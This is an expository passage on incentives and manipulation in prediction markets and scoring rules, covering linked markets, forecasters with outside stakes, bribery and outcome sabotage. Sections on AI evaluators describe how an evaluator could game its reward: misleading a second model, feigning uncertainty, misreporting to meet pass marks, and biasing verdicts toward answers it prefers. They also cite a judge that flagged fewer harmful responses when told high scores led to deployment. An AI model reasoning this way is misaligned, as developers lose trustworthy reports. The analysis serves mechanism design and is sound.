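A price on a prediction market is a risk-neutral probability, which mixes belief with the value of money in each outcome. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (Portnaya, 2026) compares such prices with a second market's price for the same bet. In 2023, Polymarket, a blockchain-based prediction market, had contracts that paid $1 if Bitcoin finished the month above a threshold. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance sold call options, which pay the amount by which Bitcoin exceeds a set price. Portnaya used a standard pricing formula to calculate from each option what a contract paying $1 above the same threshold should cost.

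Polymarket's prices were generally higher than the option-implied values, although one of the three contracts was cheaper on Polymarket most of the time. The contract on Bitcoin exceeding $27,000 at the end of September averaged 40.4 cents on Polymarket over 214 hourly observations, compared with an average option-implied value of 34.8 cents. The average gap over all three contracts was 6.3 percentage points. The gap was largest when the option-implied probability was low, which Portnaya takes as a sign that speculators overpay for long shots. Trading costs and the bid–ask spread came to about 4 points, so much of the gap would have been hard to exploit.

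Risk aversion alone can't explain such a gap among people who trade freely on both exchanges, because two contracts with the same payoff provide the same insurance. It could explain the gap if the exchanges had different customers. Suppose option traders also put the probability at 40.4% but, because they owned Bitcoin, valued an extra dollar less when Bitcoin was high. By the marginal-utility formula, the gap would require a dollar to be worth 21% less to them if Bitcoin passed the threshold than if it didn't. With logarithmic utility, they would have to be 27% richer if it passed. Bitcoin averaged $26,665 during the sample, so finishing above $27,000 would not usually make even someone who owned nothing else that much richer. Hedging therefore probably doesn't explain most of the gap, unless option traders had borrowed heavily to buy Bitcoin.

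The option benchmark is uncertain. A $1 bet on a threshold is roughly equivalent to buying call options just below it and selling call options just above it. Portnaya's formula assumes that both options reflect the same expected volatility. The paper says that Bitcoin options are "left-skewed" and that correcting for this would widen the gap. But the term usually means that options with higher thresholds reflect lower volatility. If that is the meaning here, the correction would shrink the gap, because the options sold would bring in less and the bet would cost more. With ten days left, if volatility fell by one percentage point for each $1,000 increase in the threshold, the gap would shrink by about 1.7 points.

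The comparison is better evidence that money moved slowly between the exchanges than that either price matched anyone's belief. It also covers only three contracts, which is too few to tell which exchange had the better probabilities.

### Losing in one market to win in another

*Composition of markets with conflicting incentives* (Dimitrov and Sami, 2010) studies two markets on related events. Alice has private information and trades in the first market. Bob sees her trade, draws a conclusion about what she knows and trades in the second market. Alice then trades in the second market too. Both markets use the logarithmic market scoring rule, and both traders are risk-neutral.

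For example, suppose Alice receives news about a company, and the news is equally likely to be good or bad. The first market asks whether the company's factory will open on time, and the second asks whether the company will make a profit this year. After good news, the chance of an on-time opening is 0.6 and the chance of a profit is 0.8. After bad news, these chances are 0.4 and 0.2. Given the news, the two events are independent. Both markets start at 0.5 and multiply the scores by $100. Bob has no news of his own, but he knows these numbers and assumes Alice's trade reflects what she believes.

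Alice's news is good. If she honestly moves the first market to 0.6, she gains $18.23 if the factory opens on time and loses $22.31 if it doesn't, for an expected profit of $2.01. Bob then moves the second market to 0.8, and she has nothing left to correct. If she instead moves the first market to 0.4, she expects to lose $6.10 there, but Bob concludes that the news is bad and moves the second market down to 0.2. She then expects to make $83.18 by moving it up to 0.8.

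| Alice's move in the first market | Expected profit there | Bob's price in the second market | Expected profit there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 (honest) | $2.01 | 0.8 | $0 | $2.01 |
| None | $0 | 0.5 | $19.27 | $19.27 |
| 0.5 to 0.4 (misleading) | −$6.10 | 0.2 | $83.18 | $77.08 |

In *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions*, Ban (2018) calls the two kinds of dishonesty reticence and deception. Here reticence earns Alice $19, the value of her news in the second market. Deception earns her the same $19 plus the $64 she expects Bob to lose by moving the price the wrong way, minus the $6 she expects to lose in the first market.

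Each market on its own is proper only for a trader who can't influence the price they find on arrival. In the second market, Alice is paid the score of her final report minus the score of Bob's price, and Bob's price depends on what she did in the first market. Her first report therefore affects her payments in both markets, but the first market's scoring rule covers only one of them. In the terms used earlier, her position in the second market is an outside stake that depends on her report, so it doesn't cancel.

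With two markets, Alice makes the false move at Bob's expense. If she could trade only in the profit market, the same trick would gain her nothing extra. She would expect to lose $63.90 by moving the price from 0.5 to 0.2 and to make $83.18 by moving it back up to 0.8. Her net gain would be $19.27, the same as if she had moved the price straight to 0.8.

Bob will soon stop trusting Alice if he knows that she will trade again. Dimitrov and Sami therefore looked for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which Alice does as well as she can and Bob's conclusions are right on average. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Moller (2010) explain the main step in *Composition of Markets with Conflicting Incentives*, a set of seminar slides on the paper. Alice trades last in the second market and has no further reason to hide anything, so that market always ends at the correct price. The total profit available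 there is therefore fixed, and Alice earns whatever Bob doesn't. If she reveals information in the first market, she earns something there but loses some of the second market's profit to Bob.

In the example, she does best in equilibrium by staying out of the first market, which then gains no information. If the second market multiplied scores by $10.50 rather than $100, she would instead move the first market to 0.57 or 0.43, in the direction of her news 85% of the time and in the opposite direction otherwise. Bob would still learn something from her trade, though less than she knew. Below about $9.75, she does best by being honest. The *limiting ratio*, as Dimitrov and Sami call it, is the highest ratio of the second market's scale to the first's at which honesty is still best. Here it is about 0.1.

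When Bob has information too, a single market can also reward dishonesty. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2010), in *Gaming Prediction Markets*, distinguish two cases. In the first, buyers of a product each see whether their own item breaks, and their experiences are related only through the quality of the batch. Their information overlaps, so each wants to trade before the others' trades reveal it, and honesty is the only equilibrium. In the second, voters in an election each know their own vote, and the votes together decide the result. Their information doesn't overlap, so a voter who waits loses nothing and learns from the others, and trading honestly right away is not an equilibrium. Chen and colleagues report that a laboratory experiment by Jian and Sami confirmed these predictions when participants traded in a fixed order. Outside these two cases the best strategy is hard to find, and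 Kong and Schoenebeck, in *Optimizing Bayesian Information Revelation Strategy in Prediction Markets*, note that earlier work had solved only special cases.

### Remedies and their costs

**Position limits**, which Kalshi's 2024 rulebook includes, reduce what a trader can earn by deceiving others. Alice has to buy 277 contracts to move the second market from 0.2 to 0.8. Suppose nobody may hold more than 25 there. If Bob trusts her, her expected total is now $7.20 if she is honest, $6.72 if she stays out of the first market and $2.18 if she misleads him, so she does best by being honest. But the second market ends at 0.62 when it should end at 0.8, because the limit also stops Alice and Bob from using what they know. An insurer with $3 million to cover would also have to cover it elsewhere.

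**Disclosure** works better against hedging than against deception. Traders who know that a purchase is insurance can move the price back without worrying that the buyer knew something they didn't. Hedgers may not want to disclose, because sellers can charge more to someone they know has to buy, and clients may want privacy. Game Point Capital, an insurer known to hedge on Kalshi, would not tell O'Boyle whether it had placed the Louisiana trades. If Alice discloses that she plans to trade in the second market, Bob stops trusting her first trade. This protects Bob, but Alice then stays out of the first market, and its price is no more informative than before.

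**Simultaneous reports** remove the incentive completely in the example. If everyone submits sealed probabilities for both events, and the operator scores each against the starting price, Alice can't influence Bob and expects $21.28 from reporting honestly in both markets. But nobody can build on anyone else's report, so the operator has to combine them. The operator also pays repeatedly for the same information. Ten people with Alice's news would each expect $19.27 for the second question, whereas a market would pay for the news once.

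The operator can also **discount later trades**. *Gaming Prediction Markets* proposes a market scoring rule in which payments shrink over time, and proves that the price then approaches the fully informed price at an exponential rate, even when traders' information doesn't overlap. Discounting makes it less profitable to wait, but it also reduces the reward for traders who get new information late.

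**Scoring related questions together** deals with the problem more directly. The operator opens one market on the four combinations of factory and profit, and Alice can bet on all of them at once. Honest trading now earns her an expected $20.57 immediately, because the market pays her for what her news implies about both profits and the factory. If she first moves the market to the bad-news probabilities and later moves it back, her gains and losses still add up to $20.57, and somebody else with the same news may correct the price before she returns. If she instead makes a small false bet on the factory alone, hoping that Bob infers the rest, Bob has reason to be suspicious, because an honest trader with bad news would have bet on profits as well. If Bob had information that complemented hers, as voters do, she might still prefer to wait.

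Joint markets also prevent related prices from contradicting each other. On Polymarket, exactly one of the outcomes in a market can come true, so their prices should add up to $1. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studies the arbitrage made possible by inconsistent prices in related bets.

Joint markets are difficult because they are so large. Twenty yes-or-no questions have 1,048,576 combinations of answers. The operator's maximum loss grows more slowly than the number of combinations. Under the logarithmic rule, a joint market that starts with all combinations equally likely can lose no more than twenty separate markets of the same scale could. But software has to keep all the prices consistent, and few people can say how each question relates to the other nineteen.

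### Linked questions for an AI evaluator

An AI evaluator often answers several questions about the same piece of work, such as whether a lemma is right and whether the proof that uses it is right. If the developer scores each answer against a fixed key and adds up the scores, each answer affects only its own score, so honesty maximises the expected total even though the questions are linked.

Alice's problem appears when a later reward depends on an earlier answer. Suppose one model states the probability that the lemma is right, and a second model uses that answer to estimate the probability that the whole proof is right. The first model then earns a reward for improving on the second model's estimate. It can earn more by misleading the second model about the lemma and then correcting the estimate. The developer can prevent this by measuring the improvement from a baseline set before the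 first model answers, or by hiding the first model's answer from the second model, which then has less information.

The choice of questions can create a similar incentive. Suppose a developer uses the Brier score and asks a follow-up question only when the first answer is between 0.4 and 0.6. An evaluator that believes the probability is 0.9 expects a score of 0.91 if it answers honestly. If it reports 0.6, it expects only 0.82 on that question, but it also gets a follow-up question on which it can expect at least 0.75. Its expected total is then at least 1.57, so it gains by pretending to be unsure. A fixed list of questions removes this incentive, but the developer then uses checks on matters that are already clear.

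Pass marks can also give an evaluator a reason to misreport its beliefs. Suppose two questions depend on the same fact, the evaluator assigns both a probability of 0.7, and it earns a reward only if its two Brier scores add up to at least 1.5. Honest answers pass 70% of the time, but answering 0.5 to both passes every time. If the pass mark is 1.9, honest answers never pass, while answering 0.9 to both passes 70% of the time. This happens even though each question's scoring rule is proper, because the reward is no longer the sum of the scores.

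A developer can score linked questions jointly without asking for the probability of every combination of answers. The logarithm of a joint probability is the logarithm of the first answer's probability plus the logarithm of the second's given the first. The evaluator can therefore report how likely the lemma is to be right, learn whether it is, and then report how likely the proof is to be right. The two logarithmic scores add up to the joint score, and twenty questions need only twenty reports. Someone must settle each question before the evaluator answers the next, and the developer doesn't learn what the evaluator would have said if the lemma had turned out differently.

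## Reporters who care how their forecast is used

People often act on forecasts. A city may build a flood barrier, or a company may cancel a product. A forecaster who gains or loses from that action has a reason to misreport, even if they value money linearly and trade in only one market. Before the 1999 state elections in Berlin, a party emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts in a betting market, hoping the price would influence voters. Chen and colleagues cite this case and note that the effect on the price was only temporary.

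### The size of the bias

Suppose the operator pays k times the Brier score, and the reporter also gains g for each unit by which the report rises, so that a report of 1 brings in g more than a report of 0. Apart from terms that the reporter can't affect, the expected total is

gr − k(r − p)².

A small increase in the report gains g per unit and costs 2k(r − p) per unit. The two balance at

r = p + g/(2k).

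With k = 100 and g = 20, the bias is 0.10, so someone who believes 0.7 reports 0.8. This lowers their expected score by 1 but gains them 2 from their outside stake. Doubling k halves the bias to 0.05 but also doubles the operator's maximum payment, and no finite k removes the bias completely.

For other scoring rules, G″(r) replaces 2k, so the bias is g/G″(r). The operator can therefore reduce the bias where it matters most by choosing a rule with a large G″ there. For example, 100 times the logarithmic score gives a bias of 0.05 at a belief of 0.5 but less than 0.01 at 0.95. The choice of rule makes no difference when a risk-averse reporter hedges, because G″ cancels in that case.

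An operator who uses the Brier score and knows that g is 20 can subtract 0.10 from every report. Reporters who expect this correction have no reason to exaggerate further, because raising the report by one more unit still gains them the same g. But the correction fails at the top of the scale, where everyone who believes 0.90 or more reports 1, so the operator can't distinguish a belief of 0.92 from 0.99. If the reporter gains from a lower forecast, the same thing happens at 0.

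If the operator doesn't know g, a report of 0.80 could come from someone who believes 0.70 and gains 20 per unit, or from someone who believes 0.90 and loses 20 per unit. The operator can work out g by asking twice, once with k = 100 and once with k = 200, but only if the reporter doesn't know how the answers will be used. An unaware reporter who believes 0.70 and gains 20 per unit would answer 0.80 and 0.75, and doubling the second answer and subtracting the first gives 0.70. If the same reporter knows that the operator will act on the result of this calculation, their best answers become 0.60 and 0.80, because a lower first answer and a higher second answer both raise the result. The operator then calculates a probability of 1, which is 0.30 too high, while the original report of 0.80 was only 0.10 too high.

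### When other traders know about the stake

In a market, the operator can leave the correction to other traders. In a model first presented in 2011, Chen and colleagues study two traders who each trade once in a market that uses the logarithmic score. Alice trades first, and her news is either good or bad. Bob sees her trade, combines it with his own news and sets the final price. Alice then receives an outside payoff that rises with the final price, and Bob knows this.

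In one of their examples, Alice's outside payoff equals the final price. Her good news alone implies a probability of 0.64, and her bad news alone implies 0.54. Whatever Bob knows, the final price is 0.10 higher if he believes her news is good. If Bob believed her report, Alice could report 0.64 after bad news, lose 0.021 in expected score and gain 0.10 in outside payoff, so Bob can't trust a report of 0.64.

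Alice can still convince Bob that her news is good by exaggerating more. After bad news, she would lose 0.10 by reporting 0.747, as much as she could gain by fooling him. After good news, she loses only 0.028 by making the same report. So there is a *separating equilibrium*, in which she reports 0.747 after good news and 0.54 after bad news, and Bob can tell which she received. The final price reflects everything both traders know, although Alice's report overstates her belief and Bob profits by correcting it. Chen and colleagues compare her exaggeration to education in Michael Spence's model of the job market, where productive workers study to distinguish themselves because studying is less burdensome for them.

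Separation is possible only if Alice is willing to exaggerate at least as far after good news as after bad news. This is always true when her news and Bob's are independent, but Chen and colleagues construct a case where it is false. The event is certain if both traders have good news and unlikely otherwise, and the traders nearly always have opposite news. After bad news, Alice therefore expects Bob to have good news, and convincing him that hers is good too would push the price to 1. In one version, she would report up to 0.66 after bad news to convince him, but only up to 0.12 after good news, so no report can prove that her news is good.

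Information can also be lost when separation is possible. In another equilibrium of the first example, Alice always reports 0.64, so Bob learns nothing from her report. She has good news 90% of the time, so he assumes a 90% chance of good news and sets the final price at 0.99 or 0.09, depending on his own news. If the price reflected both traders' news, it would be 1 or 0.9 instead of 0.99, and 0.1 or 0 instead of 0.09. In a *pooling equilibrium* like this one, Alice sometimes or always makes the same report after different news.

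Chen and colleagues give several reasons to expect separation. One is that Bob shouldn't suspect Alice of hiding bad news if making her report with bad news would lose her more than she could gain by fooling him. That argument doesn't rule out the pooling equilibrium in their example, which Alice prefers. She loses 0.025 on average by separating but 0.002 by always reporting 0.64, and her average outside payoff is the same either way. The model shows that a known stake doesn't have to destroy information, but not that traders will reach the equilibrium that preserves it.

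Full revelation becomes impossible if Bob is unsure whether Alice has a stake and the stake, if it exists, is large enough. Without a stake, Alice gains nothing from convincing Bob, so after good news she simply reports 0.64. If she has a stake and gets bad news, she can make the same report and lose only 0.021. Bob can't tell the two cases apart, even if he knows how likely she is to have a stake. In the example, she gains from doing this whenever the stake is more than about a fifth of its assumed size. A public register of traders' interests could therefore make prices more informative without changing those interests.

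### Deducting the gain from the payment

An operator who knows the reporter's gain can deduct it from the payment instead of correcting the report. Boutilier calls such a payment formula a *compensation rule*. In the earlier example of the mayor's ceremony, suppose the mayor rents the banquet hall if the forecast chance of rain is at least 0.6. The forecaster earns 100 times the Brier score, plus a favour worth 4 from the hall's owner if the mayor rents it.

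Most changes in the report bring no outside gain, but raising it to 0.6 brings 4. A forecaster whose true probability p is between 0.4 and 0.6 therefore reports 0.6, because the expected loss in scoring payments, 100(0.6 − p)², is less than 4. To halve the width of this range, the mayor would have to quadruple the scoring payments.

Keeping the threshold secret doesn't solve the problem. If the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, raising the report by 0.01 within that range increases the chance of the favour by 5 percentage points. g is then 20, and a forecaster who believes 0.55 reports 0.65.

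Under a compensation rule, the mayor deducts 4 from the forecaster's payment whenever she rents the hall. The deduction cancels the favour, leaving only the Brier score, so honesty is optimal again. Boutilier proves that every compensation rule that makes honesty optimal consists of a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. In the earlier example with g = 20, the operator would charge the reporter 20r. This charge also works for beliefs above 0.90, where subtracting 0.10 from the report fails.

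The mayor has to know what each decision is worth to the forecaster in each kind of weather, but the forecaster needs to know much less. The mayor can keep her threshold secret if she promises to deduct whatever the forecaster gains from her decision, and if the forecaster can later verify what she decided.

A large stake can make the deduction so big that the forecaster won't take part. If the favour is worth 90, someone who puts the probability at 0.7 expects a score of 79 and a deduction of 90, and so expects to lose 11 by giving a forecast. If they think the mayor will rent the hall anyway, they do better to say nothing and keep the full 90. The mayor can fix this by adding 15 to every payment, so that an honest forecaster always expects at least 90 in total, but that is a lot to pay for advice about a single ceremony. Boutilier recommends consulting experts whose stakes are small or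 whose interests match the decision maker's, or employees who are required to give a forecast.

Errors about the stake have limited effects. If the mayor deducts 4 for a favour worth 5, the forecaster still gains 1 from it, and only forecasters whose believed probability is between 0.5 and 0.6 misreport. Boutilier's general bound on the size of a misreport grows with the square root of the uncertainty about the expert's benefits. The harm to the mayor is also limited, because the two venues are equally good for her at 0.6 and nearly so just below it. Boutilier suggests choosing a G that bends most sharply near such thresholds, where misreports can change the decision.

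When experts care about the decision, consulting several of them in sequence costs more than in an ordinary market scoring rule. An expert who likes the current decision loses by changing it and may prefer not to participate. Boutilier finds that the decision maker generally has to subsidize every expert, so the cost grows in proportion to their number.

### Many experts and a fixed budget

Boutilier also suggests making the decision partly random, so that a slightly higher forecast only slightly raises the chance that the mayor rents the hall, and argues that this could make honesty optimal even if the mayor is unsure of the forecaster's benefit. But randomizing only replaces a jump in the forecaster's gain with a slope, which produces the bias g/G″. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, consider any decision that depends at all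 on the beliefs of experts who may have private stakes in it. They prove that no payment rule with a finite budget guarantees the decision that honest reports would have produced, even if the decision maker discounts the reports or randomizes.

Their main example is a city that asks n experts for the probability of a severe flood. It will spend $30 million on barriers, plus $100 million times the average answer. Expert i gains Cᵢ for every dollar the city spends, perhaps because of ties to a construction company. Let β be the city's total budget for paying the experts, and let ℓ be the increase in spending as the average goes from 0 to 1, here $100 million.

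The bias formula gives the effect on spending if the city divides the budget equally and uses the Brier score, so that k = β/n. One expert's report has a weight of 1/n in the average, so g = Cᵢℓ/n. The bias in that expert's report is g/(2k) = Cᵢℓ/(2β). If all the stakes favour more spending and no report reaches 1, the biases together raise spending by

γℓ²/(2βn),

where γ is the sum of the Cᵢ. With 20 experts, a budget of $5 million and a combined stake of 5 cents per dollar spent, the city spends $2.5 million too much. Wüthrich and colleagues prove that, for small stakes, no payment rule can do better than this in the worst case, apart from constants and a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

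They point out that a city can reduce manipulation by consulting more experts without raising its budget. With 100 experts, the same combined stake would raise spending by only $0.5 million, assuming the new experts have no stakes of their own. If each of them gains as much per dollar as each of the first 20, γ rises in proportion to n and the city still overspends by $2.5 million. It therefore helps to consult more climate scientists if few of them have ties to builders, but not to consult more builders.

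Wüthrich and colleagues also design an *adaptive-payment mechanism*, in which misreporting lowers an expert's expected payment more where it has more influence on the decision. Suppose there is one expert, and spending depends on the forecast only between 0.4 and 0.6. The mechanism then uses a G that bends three times as sharply inside that range, and half as sharply outside it, as the G it would use for a decision that depends equally on every part of the scale. They prove that this mechanism is close to the best possible for decisions that change linearly within a range and are constant outside it.

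Scoring can't prevent manipulation at a sharp threshold. If a city builds a bridge whenever the forecast reaches 0.8, an expert who believes 0.799 can change the decision by reporting 0.8, losing almost nothing in expected score. Wüthrich and colleagues show that when a decision jumps by an amount d, there are always some beliefs for which manipulation changes it by at least d/16, however large the budget and however small the stakes.

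They get a more encouraging result when the experts have no stakes of their own but a construction company may bribe them. If the company earns 5% of whatever the city spends, a budget of $100 million is enough to deter bribes with one expert, $5 million with 20, and $1 million with 100. In their model, the company has to promise the experts a share of everything the city spends, including the $30 million it would have spent anyway. A large enough budget makes the experts so reluctant to misreport that the company's earnings from the extra spending don't cover the bribe. If the company could instead offer a share only of spending above $30 million, no finite budget would be sufficient under their formula.

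### Manipulated prices in the laboratory and in the field

Two experiments on manipulated prices seem to disagree. In a laboratory experiment published by Hanson, Oprea and Porter in 2006, participants each had some private information about an asset's value and traded the asset with one another. In one version, half of them received extra money if the median price was higher, whatever they knew about the asset. Chen and colleagues report that these traders did try to raise the price, but it remained as accurate as before because the other traders were willing to trade at lower prices.

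Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a website where users bet with a virtual currency that they could convert into donations to charity. The questions included elections, wars and progress in artificial intelligence. For each market, they randomly chose whether to push the price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 points or do nothing. They excluded any market where a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 units of the currency, or $2. The average market had 27 traders at the time. The table gives the difference in average price between the markets they pushed up and those they pushed down.

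| Time after the bet | Difference in price (percentage points) | Share of the original difference that had disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 | – |
| 1 week | 7.5 | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 | 44% |

The 60-day figure is clearly above zero but fairly imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 8 points. In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices up or down by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, spending an average of $15.72 per market. The difference again shrank but remained six days later, so the persistence in the first experiment probably wasn't due to the lack of cash prizes.

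In their model, other traders don't fully reverse such a bet because they dislike risk, have limited money and may take the new price as evidence. They may fail to reverse a hedge for the same reasons. In a simulation with eleven traders who disagreed widely and learned nothing from the price, the price moved only about 40% of the way back. If the traders adopted the market price as their own belief, it wouldn't move back at all.

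The data fit this explanation reasonably well. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the difference disappeared within a week, compared with 17% in markets with fewer. Where the forecasting site Metaculus hosted the same question, 47% disappeared, compared with 23% elsewhere, perhaps because traders could check the price against another forecast. Neither comparison is quite significant at the 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways.

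The laboratory traders knew that some participants were being paid to raise the price, though not which ones, so they had good reason to doubt high bids. They also had specific information about the asset's value. Manifold's users had no warning, and a 5-point move on a question about a distant election could easily have reflected real news. Camerer's racetrack bets, which he cancelled before the race, lost their effect within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest this may be because racing bettors agreed more closely about what the odds should be.

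The experiments also measured different things. Hanson and colleagues tested whether manipulation made prices less accurate, while Rasooly and Rozzi tested whether it moved them. After 60 days, the average bet had moved the price by about 2.8 points. If the price would otherwise have been right, that shift lowers the expected Brier score by only 0.0008. Laboratory experiments can usually run only a few markets, so they would be very unlikely to detect such a small loss. The shift could still change a decision if the price was near a threshold.

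Neither result shows that interested traders can move every market. Rasooly and Rozzi chose markets that were cheap to move, and a $2 bet would not noticeably move a large election market. But they made only one bet in each market, and they point out that repeated bets might have a larger effect.

When other traders partly correct a manipulated price, they also weaken the incentive to manipulate it. Suppose an interested trader gains 20 per unit of the final price, and other traders remove 44% of any change before somebody acts on the price. Raising the report by one unit then raises the final price by only 0.56, so g falls from 20 to 11.2. With k = 100, the bias in the trader's report falls from 0.10 to 0.056, and the bias left in the final price is 0.031.

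### When an AI evaluator's verdict selects an answer

Developers often use an AI evaluator's scores to choose between answers or models. If the evaluator prefers one candidate, g is the value to the evaluator of that candidate being selected, in units of reward, multiplied by the increase in the candidate's chance of selection per unit of the report.

Suppose an evaluator states the probability that an answer is correct, and the developer selects the answer if that probability is higher than a rival's score. The evaluator earns the ordinary Brier score, with k = 1, and gains 0.2 if the answer is selected. If the rival's score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then g is 0.2 and the bias is 0.10. If the evaluator knows that the rival scored 0.8, it faces a threshold, like the forecaster who knows when the mayor will rent the hall. With a belief of 0.7, it can report just over 0.8,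 lose 0.01 in expected score and gain 0.2. It would do the same with any belief between about 0.35 and 0.8. Hiding the other scores from the evaluator therefore reduces the largest misreports, but it doesn't make honesty optimal.

In some training setups, the value of selection is an explicit part of the reward. A developer might train an evaluator together with the model that writes the answers and reward both when users like the selected answer. The developer knows this value and can deduct it from the evaluator's reward, as in a compensation rule, or leave it out from the start. A preference that the evaluator picked up in training is harder to correct for, because nobody knows its size. The judge that flagged fewer harmful responses when told that high scores would lead to deployment may have had such a preference, though the experiment couldn't establish this. The developer can still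 increase the weight on accuracy, which reduces the bias without an estimate of the preference.

Even an evaluator that doesn't care which answer wins can have a stake in the selection if the developer checks only the selected answers. An evaluator that believes an answer has a 0.3 chance of being correct expects a Brier score of 0.79 if the developer selects and checks it, and nothing otherwise, so it gains by exaggerating enough to get the answer selected. Othman and Sandholm (2010) studied a similar problem and found that no scoring rule strictly rewards honesty if a decision maker always takes the option with the highest reported chance of success and sees only that option's result.

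A developer can check an answer it rejected, whereas a company can't observe the sales of a product it never launched. If the developer checks every selected answer and a random 10% of the rejected ones, and multiplies the scores for the rejected ones by ten, the evaluator's expected score doesn't depend on whether the developer selects the answer. An evaluator that cares only about its score then does best by reporting its belief.

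## Reporters who can change the outcome

Forecasters who can influence an event have a stake in it even if they own nothing that depends on it. A proper scoring rule pays more, on average, for honest forecasts of predictable events, so these forecasters gain by making the event more predictable. Under the Brier score, an honest report of 0.5 earns 0.75 and an honest report of 1 earns 1. A forecaster who turns a toss-up into a certainty therefore gains 0.25 times the scale of the payments.

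### The reward for predictable events

Suppose a software company asks an engineer whether a product will ship on time, and pays her $100 times the Brier score. She believes the chance is 0.5, so she expects $75. If she holds back her part of the code, the product will certainly be late, and she can report 0 and earn $100. She gains from this sabotage if it costs her less than $25, including any risk to her job. She could earn the same extra $25 by working weekends until an on-time release was certain, but it is usually easier to delay a project than to rescue it. Either way, she reports what she believes, so the company gets an accurate forecast, but its payment may have caused the delay.

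In general, a reporter with belief p gains p(1 − p) times the scale by making the outcome certain in either direction. That is $21 at a belief of 0.7 and $9 at 0.9. Reporters with less influence gain much less. If the engineer can change the probability by only 0.1, she gains $1 at a belief of 0.5. At 0.7, she gains $5 by raising the probability and loses $3 by lowering it, so a reporter with little influence tends to make the likelier outcome even more likely.

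The engineer's incentive also depends on when the company asks for her report. If she has already reported 0.7, she will receive $91 for an on-time release and $51 for a late one, so she no longer gains from a delay. The company can therefore discourage planned sabotage by asking without warning. This doesn't help if she was already pessimistic, because after reporting 0.3 she earns $40 more if the product is late.

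Advisers can make events predictable without sabotage by recommending a predictable course of action. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends a project and predicts its outcome, knowing that the client will follow the recommendation. Suppose the best project could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad project always leads to the same poor outcome. Under their version of the Brier score, an honest prediction earns 0.1 on average for the best project and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one.

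Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes to remove this incentive by making several predictors compete in a zero-sum contest. For example, the client could pay each of two equally informed experts their own score minus the other's. Steering the client towards a predictable project would then raise both scores equally, and neither expert would gain. But this wouldn't stop the engineer's sabotage if she kept it secret. Her rival would report 0.5 and score $75, while she would score $100, so she would still gain $25.

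### Paying for success

In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it never rewards reporters for actions that harm the principal (the person or organisation that wants the forecast). They worry that a market on terrorist attacks could reward terrorism and a company's internal market on a product launch could reward sabotage.

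For a yes-or-no event that the principal wants to happen, a reporter never gains from sabotage if G, the expected score of an honest reporter, never falls as the event becomes more likely. Under the Brier score, G falls as the probability rises from 0 to 0.5, but the company can correct this by adding a $100 bonus for an on-time release. The bonus doesn't change what the engineer reports for a given belief, but it does change which outcome she prefers. At a belief of 0.5, she now expects $125 if she doesn't interfere, $100 if she makes the product late, and $200 if she makes sure it is on time. With a bonus of only $50, she would still gain by making sure the product was late whenever her belief was below 0.5.

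The company can recover $100 by deducting it from every payment. An honest reporter then expects $100 times p², and the payments for a report r are

100(2r − r²) if the product is on time, and −100r² if it is late.

This is equivalent to selling the engineer shares that each pay $1 if the product is on time, at a price that starts at zero and rises as she buys more. If she thinks the chance of that is 50%, she buys shares until the next one costs 50 cents, which gets her 100 shares for $25. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from special cases, any rule that makes an adviser honest about both the best action and its expected value must give or sell the adviser shares in the client's project. The price the adviser is willing to pay reveals the project's expected value, but the client can't strictly reward honesty about anything else, such as the chance of one outcome. With several advisers,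 the client generally can't let any of them sell shares short, because a short seller profits if the project fails.

An ordinary market scoring rule does let traders profit from failure. In the earlier example, Bob thought the event would probably happen, but once he had moved the displayed probability from 0.7 to 0.6, he would be $20 better off if it failed, at a scale of $100.

Removing this incentive for everyone is expensive. Suppose ten employees all believe 0.7. In an ordinary market that starts at 0.5, the first to trade expects $4 and the others expect nothing. If the company instead sells shares to each employee separately on the engineer's terms, each expects $49, for a total of $490. The company pays ten times for the same information because any of the ten might be able to sabotage the project. More generally, Shi and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the cost of a principal-aligned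 mechanism, relative to one without this protection, grows in proportion to the number of reporters.

If the company shrinks the payments to avoid this cost, it also weakens the incentive for accuracy. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues measure that incentive by how much a reporter can lose by always giving the same answer. With a Brier score worth up to $100, someone who always reports 0.5 earns $25 less than an honest reporter who knows the outcome, and other fixed answers can cost the reporter even more. Boutilier notes that Shi and colleagues' reporters also have no interest in the event beyond the payment. An engineer who expected a promotion if the product failed would need a larger bonus.

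### Traders inside an organisation

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, model a market where employees bet on whether a corporate project will meet its deadline. The employees start with different opinions, so optimists bet on success and pessimists bet against it. Each can also spend effort to change the odds. The optimists help the project and the pessimists hinder it, so some of their effort cancels out and is wasted.

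The two traders' efforts don't cancel out completely. If the traders are equally risk-averse, each adds effort until the marginal cost of effort is proportional to the gap between their belief and the price. Suppose the price is 0.20, and the optimist's odds are three times the market's while the pessimist's are a third. Their probabilities are then 0.43 and 0.08, which are 0.23 above the price and 0.12 below it. If the cost of effort is quadratic, the optimist works almost twice as hard, and the market makes success more likely. When the price is above 0.5, the pessimist works harder and the market makes success less likely. The traders' combined efforts therefore move the price toward 0.5, but never past it, and make the event less predictable, whereas a lone reporter gains by making it predictable.

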